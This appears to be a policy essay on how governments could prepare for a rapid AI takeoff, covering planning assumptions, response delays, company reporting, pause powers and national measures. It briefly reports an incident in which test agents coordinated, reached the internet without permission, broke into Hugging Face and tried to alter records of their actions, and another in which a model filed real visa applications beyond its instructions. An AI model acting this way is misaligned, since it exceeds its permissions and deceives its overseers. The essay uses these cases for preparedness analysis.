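The exercises differ on how many developers would be in front at the decisive point. Players of Intelligence Rising often finish together, *AI 2027* has one clear leader, and the Ottawa workshop included one version with a single superintelligence developer and another with two or more. These exercises don't give a government grounds to plan around either a single leading company or an even race.

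## What omission does to preparedness, and what preparation would require

Participants in AI crisis exercises tend to finish with a list of things they wish the government already had, such as a way to shut down selected data centres or a communication channel with Beijing. Someone has to plan and pay for these measures before a crisis. If official documents omit sudden takeoff, few officials have a reason to do so, though it is easy to exaggerate the effect of including it.

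### How a scenario becomes a plan

British emergency planners start from a planning assumption, which is usually a number. If up to half the population might fall ill with symptoms, as in the 2026 register's pandemic scenario, a hospital manager can work out roughly how many beds and nurses to find. Planners have no such numbers for a takeoff. A usable assumption might be that AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, that the government hears about it six weeks later, and that after another three months the company's AI can break into networks better than any human team. These figures are invented, and official ones would probably be wrong too, but somebody responsible for water companies' computers could use them to estimate how many flaws the companies could fix in three months. Without such figures, that person will plan for attackers who improve at the usual pace.

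An assumption also needs a department responsible for acting on it. If a company told the UK government that its AI was now improving itself without help, it isn't clear which department would have to act. Officials settled this long ago for pandemics by making the health department responsible for the risk.

The owner then needs legal powers and money. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations quickly, but Parliament has to approve them within seven days and they lapse after 30 days. Ministers could probably use the act once an AI system had cut off the power. Whether they could use it to stop a research project that hadn't hurt anyone is much less clear, and they could not use it to shut down a data centre in Texas. Lawyers could work through these points in a few months before an emergency, if somebody asked them to. Leaving the scenario out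 of official documents also makes funding harder to get, because a team that wants ten more staff has to justify them to the Treasury and would have no official document to cite.

Rehearsal shows whether the owner can use the powers. Predd, Chessen and Smith explain that each of RAND's Day After AGI scenarios is both an acute crisis and a signpost on the path to transformative AI. This makes the scenarios useful for rehearsal, because players practise recognising an early event as well as responding to it.

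Signposts come last, and they depend most on the scenario. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the Government Office for Science recommends that departments ask how they would know the world was moving towards a particular scenario, and what they would have to measure. A British team that works through Take-Off will soon be asking how much AI research AI does. A Canadian team using Policy Horizons Canada's four scenarios has no reason to ask that, or to treat Anthropic's published figure of 26% as more than another news item.

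The British advice also includes backcasting, in which a team picks a desirable future and works backwards from 2030 to find the steps that lead there. Take-Off is not a desirable future, but a team could choose a version of it in which the government kept control, and ask what had to be in place in 2027 for that to happen.

Some preparation happens without any scenario. The United States scrapped its long-range futures unit in 2025 but still set up a task force on superintelligence a year later. Hospitals have generators and banks have backup sites because of other dangers, and both would help in a takeoff. So leaving out the scenario mainly harms preparations that no other risk calls for, such as finding ways to see what is happening inside AI laboratories.

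### What happened with Britain's pandemic plans

Covid-19 tested this whole process, because Britain had a pandemic on its register, with an owner, a strategy and rehearsals. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, still concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19.

Britain based its pandemic planning on a single scenario, influenza. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza from spreading. Planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to containing a disease. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and officials had not worked out what a national lockdown would involve.

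The register did include other new diseases. Its 2017 edition had an entry for emerging infections, with a worst case of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was an emerging infection, and it went on to kill more than 200,000 people in the UK, about 2,000 times as many as in that worst case. AI is in a similar position today. The British system covers it, but as a chronic risk that spreads disinformation and takes jobs.

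Health officials had even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak four years before Covid-19. In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated the arrival of MERS, a related disease, and participants identified quarantine and contact tracing as subjects for further work. Little of that reached the national strategy, which makes it harder to blame the gaps on a failure of imagination.

Influenza was at the top of the register for twelve years, but Britain was still badly prepared for it. Exercise Cygnus, an October 2016 simulation of a severe influenza pandemic, found that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with one. Officials then left much of the follow-up undone, partly because the government moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. If Take-Off entered the register tomorrow and followed the same course, by 2038 Britain would have an outdated AI strategy and would have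 run exercises without acting on much of what they found.

Omitting a variant left specific gaps, and a listed risk got much less preparation than its rank suggested. Adding a takeoff to official scenarios would make the later steps possible but not likely. South Korea's experience supports that reading. It built much of its testing and tracing capacity after a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, while years of planning documents had not led Britain to do the same.

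Nobody will live through a small takeoff first, but an AI incident could serve part of the same purpose. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the nearest candidate so far. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident gives planners a real event to work from, and it involved AI at its present level. But planning around it has the same weakness as the influenza plan. A government that prepares only for agents that escape from a test may miss a takeoff in which the AI stays inside the company and does what the company's managers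 want.

The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, bring in outsiders to challenge its plans, and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The first two recommendations would also work well in preparing for a takeoff. Exercises would have to be more frequent, because a takeoff lasting a year or two could start and finish between them.

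### Warning time and response time

Any plan of this kind fails if a government takes longer than the warning time to notice the first clear sign of a takeoff, agree on what it means, decide what to do and act.

Some recent delays give a rough idea of response times. The table compares them with a takeoff of eight months.

| Delay | Length | Compared with an eight-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI model's first unauthorised visa application to public disclosure (May to October 2026) | About 5 months | Over half |
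| From Anthropic's July 2026 models to METR's published view of them | 16 weeks | Nearly half |
| Time the US Super Intelligence Force has to settle the government's role | 120 days | About half |
| From the date on the first British AI scenarios to their publication | 15 months | Nearly twice as long |

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. Officials processed none of them, and no harm resulted. Anthropic reported the episode itself, but the public learned of it only about five months after the model first acted outside its instructions. The company may not have known for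 some of that time.

In a crisis, the total delay would be shorter than the sum of these delays, because several could run at once and officials move faster when they are frightened. But each one still looks substantial compared with eight months.

The foresight cycle is also slow. The first British AI scenarios date from 2023 but came out in April 2025. In figures the Government Office for Science later cited, the length of software task that AI could finish rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, which means it doubled roughly every three months.

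If the pace was steady, the length of tasks AI could complete grew from 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 75 minutes by the day the scenarios came out. The new set appeared in June 2026, when its latest task-length figure was already four months old. At the same pace, task length would more than double in that time. The office warns that the measure covers one kind of work at partial reliability, so a 180-fold increase in task length does not mean AI became 180 times as capable. The increase is still a fair measure of how quickly a description of AI goes out of date.

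Officials may have worked with the first scenarios before the public saw them, and long-range scenarios don't need monthly updates. The problem is that updates are scheduled by date. An office could instead promise a four-page update on which assumptions had changed whenever an agreed measure had moved far enough. A review after every fourfold rise in task length would have come about every six months in this period, and less often if progress had slowed.

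A government can save far more time by making decisions beforehand than by publishing faster, because its response then consists mostly of carrying out those decisions.

### What preparation would contain

Chan, Winter and colleagues have written one of the fullest recent lists of preparations. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges.

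RAND's Freedom of Action strategy came out in the same month, September 2026. As Clark summarises it, the strategy has four parts:

- Build an ecosystem in which people and AI can coexist, through investment in AI safety, tools that preserve human agency and ways to share the benefits.
- Build a security architecture, with tools to see what AI developers are doing at home and abroad and to verify agreements.
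- Overhaul the national security agencies so that they can cope with AI and use it.
- Help citizens, companies and governments respond, including with "break-glass plans" for crises.

The two lists overlap a good deal, which is encouraging, though people in this field read each other's work and collaborate. Anthropic's Clark, for instance, co-wrote the other list.

Governments first need to know what is happening inside AI companies, because all other preparation depends on it. A company uses its best AI internally before anyone else sees it, so much of its research could become automated without outsiders noticing. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider standard company reports on three subjects. The first is how likely an intelligence explosion is, including how a company divides its research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power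 to run AI researchers. Economists need that split to estimate whether returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate. The second is how much of the work AI does and how fast it improves. The third is how companies oversee AI that takes part in important research decisions.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for this purpose. They point out that the existing data consists mainly of benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. They also want to know two things that a count of AI-written code would not show: whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates.

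Companies already have some reporting duties. But Chan, Winter and colleagues think the frameworks they consider mandatory, including laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. A stronger option is to place outside auditors in the companies permanently. American nuclear regulators already keep inspectors at power stations, and bank examiners work similarly. An auditor on site could notice within a day something that might take a quarter to appear in a written report.

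With this information, a government could attach actions to signposts. It might require monthly reports once AI did a quarter of a company's research, an outside review before each new internal model once AI did half, and a meeting of ministers if the pace of progress then doubled. These thresholds are illustrative, except for the half, which Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger for revising slow scenarios. The interval between reports matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's share climbed to 26% in only five months, so a yearly report could have missed the whole rise. A company just under a threshold would also be tempted to change how it counts, which is another reason to want an auditor.

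Authority to slow or stop development is the most contested item. A government with this authority could allow a company to continue only while it met certain safety conditions, such as reliable monitoring of its AI researchers. It could limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, which the group's summary calls a speed limit. Or it could arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads while everything else, including hospitals' software, kept running. This last option would be the easiest to defend in public, but operators would need to be able to tell workloads apart before the emergency.

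A speed limit is hard to put into practice because somebody has to define its unit. Task length would be a poor choice, since a model can improve at software without improving at other tasks. METR's proposed unit, based on computing power, is better in principle but takes months of work to estimate, so nobody could tell whether the limit had been exceeded until the quarter was over, and it would not restrain much.

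Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that such powers could do harm. A badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite, and any delay would postpone benefits such as medical cures. An intelligence explosion could also weaken checks on power within governments, which is one of the main dangers, and a strong new power for the executive might make it worse. Courts or legislatures would need a role they could perform within days.

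Verification tools would let rivals agree to slow down without trusting each other. A takeoff driven by software is hard to observe from outside because it requires no new factory, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a data center is serving customers or improving AI. Research into verification methods takes years, so it would need to start well before governments want to sign a treaty.

Preparation would require emergency plans for cyber-attacks, biological incidents, sudden unemployment, international instability and loss of control. Chan, Winter and colleagues give a reason to start with physical defences. AI may speed up both attack and defence in computer security. In biology, it might help to design both a virus and a vaccine quickly, but the virus then spreads by itself, while the vaccine has to be manufactured and injected person by person. A planner with a limited budget should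 therefore start with the defences that AI can't speed up.

Forethought also suggests that officials could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for them to use advanced AI, and test such tools on ordinary decisions now. This would let the government respond faster, but it would also make the government more dependent on systems it might one day have to switch off. Emergency plans should therefore include a way to work without them.

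### What would be worth having anyway

If AI developed slowly, some of these measures would still be worthwhile, but others would be expensive mistakes. The judgements in the table are rough.

| Preparation | Value without a takeoff | Cost if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits of AI research inside companies | Moderate: regulators understand accidents better | Staff time, and a risk of leaked trade secrets |
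| Agreed signposts | Moderate: they also reveal a slowdown | Small |
| Emergency plans and backup communications | High: they help in cyber-attacks and power cuts | Small to moderate |
| Faster vaccine production | High: it helps in any pandemic | Large, but mostly justified by other risks |
| Verification research | Moderate: narrower AI agreements need it too | Moderate |
| A pause power held in reserve | Low, except after serious accidents | Small if nobody misuses it |
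| A speed limit in force from today | Low | Delayed cures and products, and possible favouritism |
| A halt to all leading AI development | Very low | Very large |

The table separates having a power from using it. A government can pass a law that allows it to pause AI research, then leave that power unused for twenty years at little expense. This is close to RAND's idea of keeping options open, though an unused power still needs safeguards and people who remember how it works.

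RAND's strategy also surveys seven more committed approaches, some of them very expensive. Under one, the United States would halt its own most advanced AI development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. Another, intended as a last resort, would create self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI, so that some people would survive and keep control over their own lives. If no takeoff came, the country would have started a war or built the settlements for nothing. It makes sense to know about these options, but not to start with them.

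Clark thinks current American policy resembles the acceleration approach, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes. He has a stake in how the government treats his company's competitors and in the policies his own company would have to follow. The comparison is also a little unfair, since the government did more in 2026 than it had before. Much of RAND's other work supports the cheaper measures in the table. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and ends with several no-regret steps. A RAND paper on resilience draws on civil defence and on the preparations for terrorism after 2001, and assigns work to companies, local authorities and individuals as well as national governments.

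The objection that resilience is enough is partly right. If a government can afford only the measures in the high-value rows, it should fund those first. But those measures would not show that a takeoff had started, or give the government a lawful way to slow one down. The takeoff scenario adds the reports and the reserve power, and neither costs much by the standards of government.

### Bodies announced and capabilities in place

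The United States has announced the most preparation. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a change of stance in two directives from June 2026, an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Both still aim for faster adoption of advanced AI. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it policy to modernise government and private computer systems and harden them against external threats. This is worth doing whether or not a takeoff happens, but it addresses threats from outside, whereas a takeoff would begin inside an American company.

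*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but decided not to publish it. The framework may contain sensible thresholds for automated research, but a British official or an American hospital can't plan around them without seeing them.

The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the force's job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six leading developers, and its chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

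The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), which limits what it can do about a company that ignores it. After the visa applications came to light, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but did not say what would happen to a company that was late.

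At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

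The next day, Hoefer reports, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for companies to prepare for and respond to incidents during the training of such systems. The agencies acted impressively fast, and shared procedures are an improvement. However, an incident system is limited as a takeoff alarm because it alerts the government when something has gone wrong, not when research is going extremely well.

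Congress separately required the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to set up an AI futures committee by April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI, including AGI, is heading, propose how the department should govern it, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. This is the closest thing in American law to a duty to consider a takeoff, though it concerns the armed forces more than power companies or employment offices.

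In June, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put forward an amendment that would add an assessment of a centralised, highly secure government project to develop AGI, including the project's contingency and emergency response plans. A country with such plans could have an excellent procedure for an accident in its own laboratory but still have none for a takeoff in someone else's.

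Britain has the best official scenario and an institute with the technical staff to test models, but no publicly named body to coordinate a response. The EU has gone further in law. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report the gravest incidents within days, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model on the European market. These powers are better suited to models released in Europe than to experiments in California. China's national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyber-attacks. This gives officials a mandate, but it doesn't show that anyone has a procedure for AI that improves itself.

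| Government | In place | Missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Task force with a charter; voluntary incident practices; a committee required by law | Legal authority for the task force; the reporting system it ordered in October |
| United Kingdom | Take-Off scenario; a testing institute; a departmental risk register | A publicly named coordinator; planning assumptions for a takeoff |
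| European Union | Deadlines for incident reports; power to restrict or recall models | Specific indicators for AI research inside companies |
| China | AI safety in the national emergency plan | Published detail on how officials would respond |

Classified plans could fill some of these gaps. They would help a security agency, but a takeoff would also involve grid operators, local councils and foreign governments, which can't rehearse plans they aren't allowed to read.

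*Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) was still urging the force in early December to build a defence for use if other safeguards fail. The force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, it will more than double between the charter's adoption and that deadline.
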